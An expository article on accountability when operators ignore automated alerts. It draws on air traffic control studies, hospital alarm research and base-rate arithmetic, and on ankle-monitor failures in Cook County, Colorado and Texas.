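# Accountability for Ignoring Automated Alerts in Policing and Other Operator Work

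## What it means to ignore an automated alert

An automated alert is a message that a machine sends to a person when data crosses a threshold or matches a record. A patrol officer may receive one when a roadside camera reads a number plate on a list of stolen cars, and a pretrial officer when a supervised person's ankle monitor leaves its permitted area. Doctors receive alerts about abnormal test results, bank analysts about unusual transfers, and air traffic controllers about aircraft on converging paths. The operator is the person who receives the alert and can act on it, delay it or dismiss it.

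Operators often do not act on automated alerts. Investigators looking into a mid-air collision or a late cancer diagnosis sometimes find that an alert arrived in time and nobody answered it. In other cases the alert was wrong and obeying it caused the harm, as when police stop the wrong driver because a database entry is out of date. Some organisations impose a duty to explain, which requires operators to record a reason when they do not act on an alert. This duty affects both kinds of error, because operators who have to justify ignoring alerts have a motive to obey more of them, including the wrong ones.

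### From sensor to record

Air traffic control has some of the best documentation of what happens between a machine's detection and a person's response. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a field study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how a conflict alert works. Radar supplies the positions of two aircraft. Software projects both paths forward for a set period, the look-ahead time, and calculates the distance between the aircraft at each projected point. If that distance is at or below the required separation at any point, the alert goes off. At many facilities, the letters "CA" then appear in red beside both aircraft on the display, and a speaker sounds. The controller has to turn to the right screen, read the altitudes, choose an instruction and radio it. The pilot has to acknowledge the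 instruction and carry it out, and the aircraft has to turn or climb. The look-ahead time must be long enough for all these steps.

Alerts in other lines of work follow a similar route. A database may replace the radar, and alerts often wait in a queue until someone opens them. At the end, there is a record of what the operator did, or that record is missing.

An alert can go wrong at any of these points. A sensor may fail. A designer may set the look-ahead time too short, so the alert comes too late to help, or too long, so it goes off for aircraft that were about to turn anyway. At one FAA facility, accident investigators found that someone had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. Failures in queues are harder to notice. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (2020), a study of incidents in the US Veterans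 Affairs health system, describes biopsy results that went only to the inbox of a clinician on maternity leave.

Non-use, meaning any failure to act on an alert, therefore comes in four kinds:

- The operator never sees the alert, as with those biopsy results.
- The operator sees it late, after the time for a useful response has passed or shrunk.
- The operator dismisses it without giving a reason. One Veterans Affairs clinician received a note asking for a correction to an order, and signed off the note without making the correction.
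- The operator overrides it with a reason, as when a doctor prescribes a drug despite a software warning and types in why.

It makes little sense to ask an operator to justify ignoring an alert that never reached the screen. Whoever arranged the routing, or failed to arrange cover for leave, should explain instead. A late response usually raises questions about staffing and priorities. If an operator dismisses an alert without giving a reason, a reviewer has no explanation to check against the facts and has to guess whether the operator used good judgement or none.

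### The arithmetic of rare events

How much blame an operator deserves for dismissing an alert depends partly on how often the alerts are right. Most people's intuition about that rate is badly wrong when the event they are meant to detect is rare.

Suppose a system monitors 10,000 events, of which 10 are real emergencies. Its detector catches 90% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of the other events.

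| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No real event | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

The operator receives about 509 alerts, and 9 of them are correct. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore about 1.8%. The rest are false alerts, sent when the event the system is meant to detect did not happen. A working system produces this result because 5% of a very large number of harmless events is far more than 90% of a very small number of real ones. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because car collisions are rare, even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

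Real systems can produce a higher proportion of false alerts than the example. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African upper-airspace system over eleven months. Expert reviewers classified 313 of them as false.

Low precision does not settle whether to respond. The rule for that is to act when

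precision × harm averted > cost of responding.

Dividing both sides by precision gives the minimum harm that justifies a response. At 1.8% precision, a response is justified only if preventing the harm is worth more than about 56 responses. If each response is a one-hour visit by one officer, that is about 56 hours of officers' time. Preventing a killing is easily worth that much time, but preventing a ten-minute breach of curfew probably isn't.

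The harm averted by responding is smaller than the harm of the event, since a response may come too late or fail. If responses work only half the time, the event has to be as bad as about 113 responses for responding to be worthwhile. The burden of responding also includes its effects on other people, so it can't be measured in hours of staff time when the response sends armed police to the door of someone who has done nothing.

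The break-even point can also change. Suppose a brief look at the screen takes a tenth of the resources of a full response and reliably separates true alerts from false ones. Looking at every alert and responding fully only to the true ones is then justified once the harm is worth about seven full responses. Alternatively, the designer can make the detector stricter. If it now catches 7 of the 10 real events and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, precision rises to about 12% and the break-even point falls to about eight responses, but the detector misses three emergencies instead of one. Allendoerfer and colleagues explain that designers of air traffic systems make the opposite choice, accepting many false alerts in order to miss few real conflicts, because a missed conflict may end in a collision.

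### One alert and the habit of ignoring them

An operator who dismisses a single alert from the detector in the table will be right about 98 times in 100. The operator may also have a good reason for dismissing it, such as having information that the software lacks or being in the middle of a more urgent task that responding would interrupt.

Routinely dismissing alerts is different from dismissing a single one, because the practice covers quiet hours as well as busy ones and alerts that looked odd as well as those that looked routine. It misses nine of the ten real events. It also feels safe for a long time, because about 55 dismissals do no harm for every one that does, and the harm may surface months later in someone else's office. Yet each alert is informative, since the chance of an emergency is 1 in 1,000 before it and about 1 in 56 after it.

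If the harm is large enough to justify 56 responses, habitually dismissing the alerts is a mistake, however reasonable each dismissal looks by itself. Otherwise, operators shouldn't be answering these alerts, and someone with authority ought to raise the threshold or switch them off, so that an identifiable person is responsible for the decision. It is hard to defend an organisation that leaves the alerts running, lets its staff ignore them, and asks for an explanation only when an ignored alert turns out to have been true.

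### Why operators do not act

False alerts are the usual explanation for why operators ignore automated alerts. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how the change affects the people left working with it. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that the problem often arises because a designer set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the event was. On this account, some of what looks like an operator's negligence results from design decisions.

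A related idea in medicine is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many alerts that need no action pay less attention to alerts over time. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) found that nurses in intensive care responded ineffectively to 57.65% of alarms, which meant silencing them, ignoring them, answering late or switching them off without finding the cause. A manual on alarm management reduced the share from 61% to 53%.

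Figures of this kind show that operators ignore alerts, but not that false alerts caused them to do so or that ignoring the alerts did harm. The air traffic evidence addresses both questions more directly. Allendoerfer and colleagues matched radar data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings. At en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, controllers made no response to 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the low-altitude warnings. None of those cases was followed by an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft come too close to each other or to an obstruction. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. The study estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances. Nuisance alerts were not necessarily false, since often the danger was real and the controller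 was already dealing with it.

The FAA had asked for the study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. By then, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, had examined 11 accidents in which controllers had not seen or heard an alert, or had not taken appropriate action on it. Accidents are so rare that a few hundred unanswered alerts will usually include none, so finding none in a sample of that size is little evidence that ignoring alerts is safe.

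Allendoerfer and colleagues feared, based on earlier research, that the nuisance alerts slowed controllers' responses to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, using radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or slow responses to true ones, as would be expected if controllers had learned to ignore the system. They had no more losses of separation either. Controllers often responded before the alert.

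This is the best field test of the popular theory, and its results go against it. It is less clear how well they apply to other work. The test compared only five facilities, and a system that is right half the time is far better than one that is right 2% of the time. More important, controllers watch the radar themselves, so the alert is a second check. A pretrial officer reading a message from an ankle monitor has no independent view of the street. False alerts may well do more damage there, but the controller data cannot show it.

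Operators can also miss alerts because there are too many, even when the alerts are true. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites counts of 950 to 987 alarms a day in intensive care, or about 40 an hour, of which 70.8% were valid. In the Veterans Affairs study, one clinician who missed test results was receiving more than 100 notifications a day. Another, covering for a colleague, received more than 200 in a day and missed an abnormal result. Cook County, Illinois, has had a similar problem with the volume of its ankle-monitor alerts. In such places, more precise alerts help only if there are also few enough for the staff to read.

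Operators' confidence in their own judgement also matters. According to Parasuraman and Riley, people tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than their own skill, and to work by hand when they trust it less. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, argues that it would be surprising if police officers simply did what a machine's output implied. She borrows the term "substitution myth" from industrial research to describe the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged.

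Operators are sometimes right to distrust automation. Research that Allendoerfer and colleagues cite found that people who depend on automation that is less than about 70% reliable would do better without it. But people can also trust automation too much. Automation bias means following a system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported, volunteers watched flight instruments with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed, those who had it gave wrong responses about 41% of the time, while those with only the instruments missed 3% of the same events. People did worse when the aid gave false information than when it gave no warning, but they also made many errors in the second case, apparently because they took the lack of a warning to mean that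 nothing was wrong. Lee and See describe a case outside the laboratory, in which the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the crew did not step in before it ran aground.

Some operators see an alert, believe it, and assume that someone else is responsible for it. The FAA study has a category, "Somebody Else's Problem", for alerts shown to controllers whose airspace they do not affect. In medicine, it can be unclear which organisation is responsible. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* (2021), a review of earlier studies, reports that primary-care doctors were unsure whether they were responsible for following up an abnormal result, which contributed to inadequate follow-up.

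Other operators know that an alert is theirs but cannot act on it, and in a log they can look the same as operators who did not care. When one air traffic controller hands an aircraft over to another, the software for a time assigns the aircraft to the second controller while the pilot is still talking to the first. If an alert goes to the second controller during that time, they cannot give the pilot an instruction. Operators in this position need to escalate the alert, which means passing it to someone with more authority or power to act, but many workplaces have no settled procedure for doing so. *The rules of actionable reporting* (2026) describes a poll of 96 delegates at a European radiology congress. Radiologists who find a tumour on a scan usually need another doctor to arrange the treatment, and 45% of the delegates had no formal policy for alerting that doctor.

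### Answering for inaction

Police work has a long history of inaction that nobody has to explain. An arrest creates paperwork that a prosecutor or judge may eventually review, while a decision not to arrest may leave no record. Joseph Goldstein, in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process* (1960, reprinted in 1998), argued that these decisions largely set the outer limit of law enforcement, since prosecutors, judges and parole boards only deal with the cases that police pass on. Yet the decisions had extremely low visibility, and hardly anyone reviewed them. His examples include officers who let a narcotics suspect go in return for information about another offender, and officers who dropped a serious assault case because the victim would not sign a complaint. He wanted procedures for continually evaluating such decisions.

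An alert log records a time, a place and a reason for concern before the officer has decided anything, so a supervisor, a court or a journalist can later find an alert that got no response. This is a considerable change for policing, which Joh describes as insular and distrustful of outsiders. Joh also notes that some of what the public knows about police use of automation comes from reviews by city inspectors general.

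However, the log covers only the inaction that a machine flagged, which leaves out most of what Goldstein was writing about. It may not distinguish an alert that nobody opened from one that an officer read and sensibly decided not to act on. It can also make good work look like neglect. For example, a controller who turned an aircraft ten seconds before the alert has no recorded response after it.

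A log does not make anyone accountable either. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences can be informal and need not follow every time, but Bovens insists that they be possible. Without that possibility, an explanation is just volunteered information. Transparency alone is also not enough, because open records do not guarantee that any particular body will examine them.

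This is a fairly demanding test for a duty to explain. If a doctor picks "not clinically relevant" from a menu and nobody ever reads the entry, the hospital has collected a reason but held no one to account. The test also applies to people above the operator. A manager who leaves an inbox unstaffed, or keeps a detector running at 2% precision, has also made a decision about alerts, but the log rarely records it.

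In signal detection theory, the standard account of how people decide under uncertainty, a person acts on weaker evidence when misses have serious consequences for them and false alarms have minor ones. A penalty for ignoring alerts puts an operator in that position, so they respond to more false alarms as well as more real emergencies. With the detector in the table, an operator who answers every alert instead of none catches nine more real emergencies and makes about 500 needless responses. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the response is and whom it affects, but an operator who has to explain only inaction has little reason to consider either.

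## Ankle-monitor alerts that courts and parole officers did not act on

Courts and parole boards use ankle monitors to track people they have released. The device sends an alert when its wearer leaves home without permission, tampers with the strap or lets the battery run down, but it cannot prevent any of these things. Someone has to read the alert, check whether it is genuine and report it to a judge or a parole board. If the wearer has disappeared, someone also has to find them. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, has an unusually full public record of failures in this process, because prosecutors have charged several people on the county's monitors with notorious attacks since 2025, and journalists then reported on their alert records.

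### From the sheriff to the chief judge

Cook County used to have two monitoring programmes, one run by the sheriff and the other by the Adult Probation Department, which is part of the chief judge's office. On 1 April 2025 the sheriff, Tom Dart, stopped accepting new people, and judges began sending all new cases to Adult Probation, which had fourteen years' experience of monitoring, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Statement from Chief Judge Timothy C. Evans*. Dart had said he could no longer run his programme safely, the Daily Herald reported in *Cook County's top prosecutor questions safety of electronic monitoring under chief judge*.

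The transfer partly followed expert advice. A review from Cook County (2022) found that communication between the courts and the sheriff was too poor for the programme to perform acceptably, and described a single agency for all pretrial supervision as best practice. However, pretrial officers cannot arrest people, as the sheriff's officers could. Fox 32 Chicago's *Loop violence puts renewed scrutiny on Cook County's troubled home monitoring program* reports that sheriff's police tracked down people who broke the rules under the old programme, but Dart said in 2022 that his department could not respond quickly to violations, according to Legal Newsline.

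Eileen O'Neill Burke, the State's Attorney (the county's chief prosecutor), called the new arrangement "a serious threat to public safety" within days and told her lawyers to object whenever a judge imposed monitoring. Chicago Appleseed, a court-reform group, disagreed in its *Statement on State's Attorney Burke's New Policy Regarding Pretrial Electronic Monitoring*, arguing that the chief judge's programme had been the better managed of the two, largely because every monitored person had an assigned pretrial officer.

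The Circuit Court of Cook County described how its staff handle ankle-monitor alerts in *Office of the Chief Judge Addresses Electronic Monitoring Procedures Following Recent Incident* (November 2025). A monitoring centre reviews every alert first. Pretrial officers then deal with ordinary compliance problems, while a specialist unit handles faulty devices and major violations, such as removing the monitor. At that time, staff had 72 hours to report a major violation to the prosecutor and the court, and lesser violations waited until the person's next court date. Pretrial officers could call the police only if there was a clear threat to public safety, such as someone cutting off the device or entering a prohibited area.

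The programme received an average of 8,500 alerts a week, or one every 71 seconds. *Staff of Chief Judge Timothy Evans was repeatedly warned*, from the local crime news site CWB Chicago, reported that 3,191 people were on monitors on 21 November 2025, which works out to between two and three alerts per person per week. Between April and September 2025, about half of the violations that officers sent to court led to a petition for sanctions or for revoking the person's release. That is a respectable rate, but it excludes the alerts officers did not send, which turned out to be the important ones.

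### Lawrence Reed's alerts

In August 2025 prosecutors accused Lawrence Reed, who was 50 and had a long criminal record, of knocking a social worker unconscious in a hospital's psychiatric ward. They asked Judge Teresa Molina-Gonzalez to jail him until trial. She refused and ordered electronic monitoring instead, and a second judge later loosened the order to give him more time outside his home. By November he could go out on Saturdays from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m., Sundays from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. and Tuesdays from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m.

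Fox News took the dates of his violations from a filing in the battery case. Cauguiran (2025) reported the alert at noon on the day of the attack in *Family IDs woman set on fire on CTA*.

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Monitoring records list a violation |
| 12–13 | Another violation |
| 14–15 | Another violation |
| 15 | A further violation the same day |
| 17, just after noon | Alert that Reed is breaking his curfew |
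| 17, about 9 p.m. | Attack on a Blue Line train |
| 17–18, overnight | More alerts, some of them about three hours after the attack |
| 18, morning | Police arrest Reed |

The violations included leaving home without permission and coming back late, and some set off "escalated alerts", which indicate long or serious non-compliance. The 17th was a Monday, when Reed had no permitted hours. Prosecutors say he poured petrol over Bethany MaGee, a 26-year-old passenger he did not know, and set her on fire. She survived with severe burns. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois charged Reed with a terrorist attack on a mass transportation system.

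The pretrial officer responsible for Reed's file may have done all that the rules required at the time. An unauthorised absence became a major violation only after 48 hours, and the entries in the filing look more like evenings and nights away than two full days. If so, each one could wait until his next court date, because the people who chose the 48-hour threshold had already decided that nobody would act quickly on absences like his.

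Monitoring staff used to report escalated alerts directly to the State's Attorney's Office. In its November statement, the court said that this practice had stopped after the office raised concerns about the volume of alerts, and that the court was considering bringing it back. The court did not say that the office had asked for the pause. State's Attorney O'Neill Burke said that her office had asked for Reed's detention but a judge had refused, and that the court's officers had no power to bring him in when he broke the rules (Wall, 2025, *Cook Co. state's attorney reflects on 1 year in office*). The two offices also disagreed about whether anyone had reported Reed's alerts before the attack, according to *Blue Line Fire Suspect Indicted in Separate March CTA Attack*, an automated news summary from Particle.news.

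The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Both offices may be partly right, since prosecutors could have complained about receiving too many alerts without wanting them to stop. It is clearer that stopping the reports was a poor response to their volume. Prosecutors can ask a judge to revoke someone's release, so they were among the few people who could have acted on an escalated alert about Reed. Sending them fewer, better-chosen alerts would have addressed the complaint while keeping them informed.

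Teamsters Local 700, the union for the sheriff's officers, blamed the transfer itself and called for the programme to be returned to the sheriff. Its members used to do the work, so the union had an interest in that conclusion.

### The three-hour rule

Charles Beach replaced Timothy Evans as chief judge of the Circuit Court of Cook County on 1 December 2025. The next day he announced a committee on how officials communicate alleged electronic monitoring violations and act on them. The court promised to publish the committee's findings in *Chief Judge Beach Announces Committee to Strengthen Electronic Monitoring Communication Processes*. It announced new rules on 28 January 2026 in *Circuit Court Strengthens Electronic Monitoring Oversight and Response Protocols*.

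A weekday absence now becomes a major violation after three hours instead of 48. Every major violation must go before a judge within 24 hours, including at weekends from 7 February. Weekend cover was incomplete because the court was still studying how many three-hour absences happened on Saturdays and Sundays before deciding how to staff a response. The sheriff's office agreed to serve warrants faster, and the court clerk agreed to put the cases on a judge's list within 24 hours.

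In November 2025, someone could be missing for 48 hours before the absence counted as major, and staff then had 72 hours to report it, for a total of five days. Under the new rule, the same steps can take at most 27 hours on a weekday.

Even so, the rule might not have prevented the attack on MaGee. If Reed stayed out continuously after the alert at noon on 17 November, he would have passed the three-hour mark at about 3 p.m., six hours before the attack, but the court would have had until the following afternoon to review his case. The rule could have stopped him in time only if one of his absences in the previous week had lasted three hours and a judge had then decided to jail him. When CBS Chicago asked whether he had been in violation for three hours at the time of the attack, the chief judge's office said it was looking into it, according to a press summary by Miller (2026) in *Roundup*.

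### Alphanso Talley and the May 2026 data

Staff broke the new rule within weeks, in a serious case. In December 2025 Judge John Lyke released Alphanso Talley on a monitor, over prosecutors' objections, while he awaited trial for armed robbery and carjacking. In early March 2026 Talley missed two curfews, and a few days later his device went dead, according to Audacy's *Judge under fire for placing suspected Chicago cop killer on home monitoring* (2026). CWB Chicago, quoted in Miller's *A 'callous capitalization on someone else's suffering'* (2026), reported that he had been out of contact for more than 17 hours before he let the battery run down for good. Staff then took more than 53 hours to tell the judge that the device had gone dark, although the rule allowed only 24, according to Particle.news.

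Talley missed a court date on 11 March and a judge issued warrants for his arrest, but nobody served them. On 25 April police followed a tracking device hidden in cash stolen from a dollar store and arrested him for the robbery. He told the officers he had swallowed drugs, so they took him to hospital. Prosecutors say he pulled a gun from under a blanket there and shot two officers, killing one of them, John Bartholomew.

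The 53-hour delay was a clear breach, and it is easy to measure because the rule sets a deadline. But the late report probably made little difference. Talley was wanted for about six weeks before the shooting, a much longer delay at a stage where the sheriff had promised only to be quicker. The police also had him in custody during the shooting and had not found the gun. A review of only the monitoring staff would miss most of this chain of events.

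In May, after repeated requests from Axios since 29 April, the court published figures on missing defendants and outstanding warrants. Axios' *246 on electronic monitoring missing in Cook County* (2026) reported that at least 246 monitored defendants were missing and had warrants out for their arrest. That was about 8% of the 3,048 people on monitors, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Nearly 1 in 12 defendants on ankle monitors in Chicago* (2026). More than half of the people in the programme faced charges involving violence or weapons. The court did not answer when Axios asked how many of the missing 246 were charged with violent crimes.

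The recorded share of people missing had risen since January. Circuit Court of Cook County (2026) attributed the rise to better detection, because absences of between three and 48 hours had not counted before, and noted that the total number of alarms had not grown. This explanation is plausible, but the number of alarms can stay level while absences get longer, so more people could still have been disappearing. The lower threshold alone also cannot explain why so many people with warrants were still at large. The court now recorded absences sooner, but the police and the sheriff were still responsible for finding the people who had gone missing.

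The same release changed the wording of the court's deadline. In January the court had promised review within 24 hours, including on weekends. In May it described staff as submitting a major violation "no later than the following business day", which for an absence on a Friday evening would normally mean Monday. The release also mentions weekend review by judges, so the practice may have been better than that sentence suggests. Still, whether staff met the deadline can depend on which version is applied.

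### When the judge already knows

In some of the worst Cook County cases, officers did report the alerts. Devon Jones, a convicted felon awaiting trial in a weapons case, was allowed to leave home only between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. on Tuesdays and Thursdays. In late August 2025, court officers told Judge Charles Burns that Jones had left home without permission on seven days between 19 and 26 August. Jones stayed on the monitor, and he later attacked and robbed a pregnant woman in a downtown station and received a ten-year sentence (Hecke, 2026, *Felon on ankle monitor gets 10 years*).

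A more disputed case followed on 8 October 2026, when Julian Mobley, a 41-year-old Chicago Transit Authority janitor, was stabbed to death at a station where he was working. Prosecutors charged Chevazz Campbell, who was on an ankle monitor as a condition of probation. They had tried at least four times to have his probation revoked over alleged curfew violations, according to Hecke's *CTA worker's killer was on ankle monitor despite repeated violations, prosecutors say* (2026). O'Neill Burke called the killing proof that the monitoring system was broken and complained that a lack of oversight had led officials to repeatedly ignore Campbell's violations, according to CBS News' *Cook County State's Attorney Eileen Burke says murder of CTA janitor proof* (2026).

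The Coalition to End Money Bond rejected this in *State's Attorney Burke Obscures the Facts to Attack Pretrial Release* (2026). It wrote that the probation department had told the court about each violation and that the court had promptly issued a warrant when Campbell failed to appear. It added that the case had no bearing on pretrial release because he was on probation for retail theft after a plea agreement with the prosecution.

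On the alerts alone, the reformers have the better argument. Prosecutors tried four times to revoke Campbell's probation over curfew violations, so someone had almost certainly reported them. Campbell's alerts, unlike Reed's, reached a court that could act on them, yet he remained free. A duty to explain that applies only to monitoring staff would therefore miss the decisions that most needed explaining in both Campbell's case and Jones's. Judges were responsible for those decisions, as were the police once there was a warrant.

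Warrants can also go unserved even when the wanted person is wearing an ankle monitor. Gregory Blount, whom prosecutors charged with robbing a hospital worker on a train in May 2026, spent months travelling around Chicago with a monitor on and warrants out for his arrest. Hecke (2026) reported in *Blue Line robber with warrants in 3 counties is caught* that police caught him because other passengers complained that he was smoking crack.

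### Dead batteries and late arrivals

Most violations are unlike these cases. The most common kind in Cook County involves the device itself, usually a low battery. The wearer should charge the device for at least two hours a day, and forgetting to can lead to a report to the court and then sanctions, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Adult Probation Electronic Monitoring Program*.

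The court considers people "absent without leave" if they stay out for three hours during curfew, if their battery runs out, or if their device loses contact with the system. A judge can then issue a warrant, and police hold the person in custody until the case returns to court. Someone who never left home can therefore be jailed because of a worn-out battery or a lost signal. To guard against this, probation staff must first check whether the cause is a device problem or an emergency. This check is the step most likely to be done poorly when staff have a day to process every serious alert.

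Reformers argue more broadly that a few terrible cases are a bad basis for policy. The Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice, an advocacy group, told Axios that the vast majority of people on monitors were succeeding. *Sheriff Dart accused of lying again about electronic monitoring* (Miller, 2025) reports the group's figures that 91% of people on monitors in Chicago were not re-arrested for any crime between January 2016 and June 2020, and only 1.75% were re-arrested for a serious felony. The group also cites a newer figure, that 94% of people released since the law changed in 2023 have faced no new charge for a violent crime while awaiting trial. That figure is less useful here because it includes people judges considered safe enough to release without a monitor.

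These figures show why an alert can accurately report a curfew violation and still be weak evidence of danger. If 1.75% of monitored people went on to a serious felony arrest, and each set off ten times as many alerts as the average for other monitored people, about 85% of alerts would still concern people who did not go on to such an arrest.

However, the figures cannot show that officials may safely leave alerts unanswered, because they cover everyone on a monitor, not just the people who disappear for one or more nights. The risk for that group may be much higher than average. Neither side has published a figure for it, though Cook County now has the records to calculate one.

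The burden of responding to alerts also goes beyond the price of a police visit. In a report on the Pretrial Fairness Act, the Illinois law that ended cash bail, Chicago Appleseed (2025) says that Cook County's heavy use of monitoring has fallen mainly on Black men. The act guarantees monitored people time outside for essentials such as food shopping and medical appointments, raises the standard for charging them with escape, and requires a review of each monitoring order every 60 days. Dart and O'Neill Burke have said that people go unmonitored during the guaranteed hours. The reformers reply that the devices record location throughout and that the law does not prevent officials from watching.

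### Colorado's six days

A similar failure happened in Colorado in 2013, involving parole officers instead of pretrial officers. Evan Ebel left prison on 28 January that year, four years early because of a clerical error at a courthouse. Parole officials rated him a high risk, but for six weeks he did everything they asked, including phoning every day. AP's *Colorado Suspect Slipped Ankle Monitoring Bracelet* used official records to reconstruct what happened next.

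| Date in March 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14, 1:54 p.m. | The monitoring company sends a tamper alert |
| 14, night | Officials leave Ebel a message telling him to come in two days later for a repair |
| 15 | Ebel misses his daily call for the first time |
| 16 | He misses the repair appointment |
| 17 | Staff record the missed appointment; by then someone has shot dead Nathan Leon, who was delivering a pizza |
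| 18 | Officers contact Ebel's father, who fears that his son has fled |
| 19, afternoon | Two officers search Ebel's flat and conclude that he has gone |
| 19, hours later | Someone shoots dead Tom Clements, the head of Colorado's prisons, at his front door |
| 20 | The state issues a warrant for Ebel's arrest |
| 21 | Ebel dies after a car chase and shootout in Texas |

The gun Ebel had in Texas was the one that had killed Clements. Clements's successor, Rick Raemisch, later asked at a press conference whether anyone thought it acceptable for an alarm to go off for six days without a response. Officials had responded by telephone on the first night, but they did not revise their view of the alert as the evidence grew, and nobody visited the flat until the sixth day. A tamper alert alone might mean a faulty battery, but it became much more worrying when a man who had never missed a call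 missed one the next day. His missed repair appointment on the third day left few innocent explanations.

Officers' workload makes the first reaction, leaving a message and moving on, easier to understand. The parole division received 817 tamper alerts a month from 1,500 bracelets, or about one for every two bracelets. Officers with high-risk parolees supervised an average of 35 of them, compared with an industry standard of 20. If all 35 wore bracelets and set off alerts at the average rate, one officer would have received about 19 tamper alerts a month, nearly one every working day.

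The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency that advises prison and parole systems, studied the Colorado system after the killings. It found that officers needed better training and supervision, and help deciding which alert to answer first when several arrived at once. It also recommended oversight of the central monitoring centre and clearer rules on whom to monitor. Raemisch did not think the department needed more staff to cut caseloads, according to CPR News' *Prisons System Lacks Guidelines for Electronic Monitoring*, although the state set up a special team to find parolees who had absconded. When reporters asked whether a response within a day would have saved Clements, Raemisch said it might have, if officers had found Ebel.

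Colorado also later adopted a two-hour rule for responding to alerts. If leaving a telephone message counts as a response, an official in Ebel's case could have met the deadline by calling at 3:30 p.m. on 14 March, and everything else could have happened as it did. A useful rule would also have to specify when an unanswered message requires a visit and when a failed visit requires a warrant.

Like Colorado, other states responded slowly to alerts. AP (2013) investigated correctional agencies and found that state probation and parole officers in Kentucky and Ohio responded to alerts only during business hours.

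### What Texas auditors found in the files

In October 2022, a parolee on an ankle monitor allegedly took part in what state auditors call "a tragic event" at a Dallas hospital, and a Texas legislator asked for an audit of how officials had supervised him. *The Department of Criminal Justice's and Board of Pardons and Paroles' Processes* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2023) covers his case and, more broadly, how parole officers handled alerts and violations between September 2021 and January 2023.

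Texas already required parole officers to investigate every alert and establish where the parolee was, what had caused the alert and whether it was a violation. The auditors examined the files of 26 parolees, 25 chosen at random and one because of the risk involved. The department could not produce notes of an investigation for 97 (18%) of the 530 alerts in those files. Officers may have investigated some of the 97 without recording it, but a supervisor could not have known that from the file.

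The auditors judged that 329 of the 530 alerts (62%) were real violations, a far higher share than in most alert systems. This figure is probably inflated, because the auditors drew their sample from parolees who already had violations on record. Even so, it weakens the idea that officers had stopped checking because the alerts were nearly always wrong.

Some real violations also never reached the parole board, because officers had not written the reports the board relies on. In 13 of the 26 cases, the parolee had evaded supervision after a warrant was issued for something else, and nobody had recorded the evasion as a further violation. The department's policy had not clearly required an investigation in that situation.

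Supervisors could have found the missing investigations in a report of officers' notes, which the company that handled the alerts could produce, but no policy required them to read it. The auditors recommended that the department use these reports to make sure officers investigate every alert, and that it document all violations. They also asked it to consider requiring a warrant for every severe violation, so that a parole panel would decide the response. They asked the board to consider written guidance on matching its decisions to the severity of a violation. The department and the board agreed. The department made its parole deputy division director responsible for its changes, with a deadline of 30 May 2023.

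The auditors warned that their sample was not representative and that its results should not be projected onto all 4,554 parolees in the group they drew it from. The 18% therefore can't be used to estimate how often Texas officers leave alerts uninvestigated, but it does show that a written duty covering every alert can go unmet in about one in six sampled cases without the department noticing.

### Deadlines and the people who miss them

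A response deadline is a simple form of accountability. A reviewer only has to compare two times, without judging whether the alert deserved attention, and so can spot a failure before anyone is harmed. But an operator can meet a deadline with a poor response, and staff who have 24 hours to report an absence have a reason to report first and check the battery afterwards. Cook County has not published how many people were jailed under the three-hour rule because of a device fault, so nobody can say whether the rule has done more good than harm.

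Someone also has to enforce a deadline, and in Cook County the office that runs the monitoring is part of the court that reviews the violations. Illinois courts are exempt from the state's public records law, as Chicago Appleseed has noted, so outsiders depend on what the court chooses to release. The court has promised regular reports since May 2026, which is an improvement.

Most of the individuals involved have not faced formal questions. In its statements on Reed and on the 2026 changes, the court announced reviews and procedures but did not mention disciplining anyone. Beach defended the judge who had released Talley, telling Fox News, "I wouldn't call it a mistake." He said the judge had made the best decision with the information available. The Texas audit names no officers and recommends no penalties. The remedies Raemisch described in Colorado were training, guidelines and supervision.

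Victims' relatives can sue, although US law places no general duty on officials to protect people from private violence. According to Particle.news, a lawsuit over the 2024 killing of Lacramioara Beldie in the Chicago area alleges that officials ignored repeated alerts and that the monitoring company failed to send one on the night she died.

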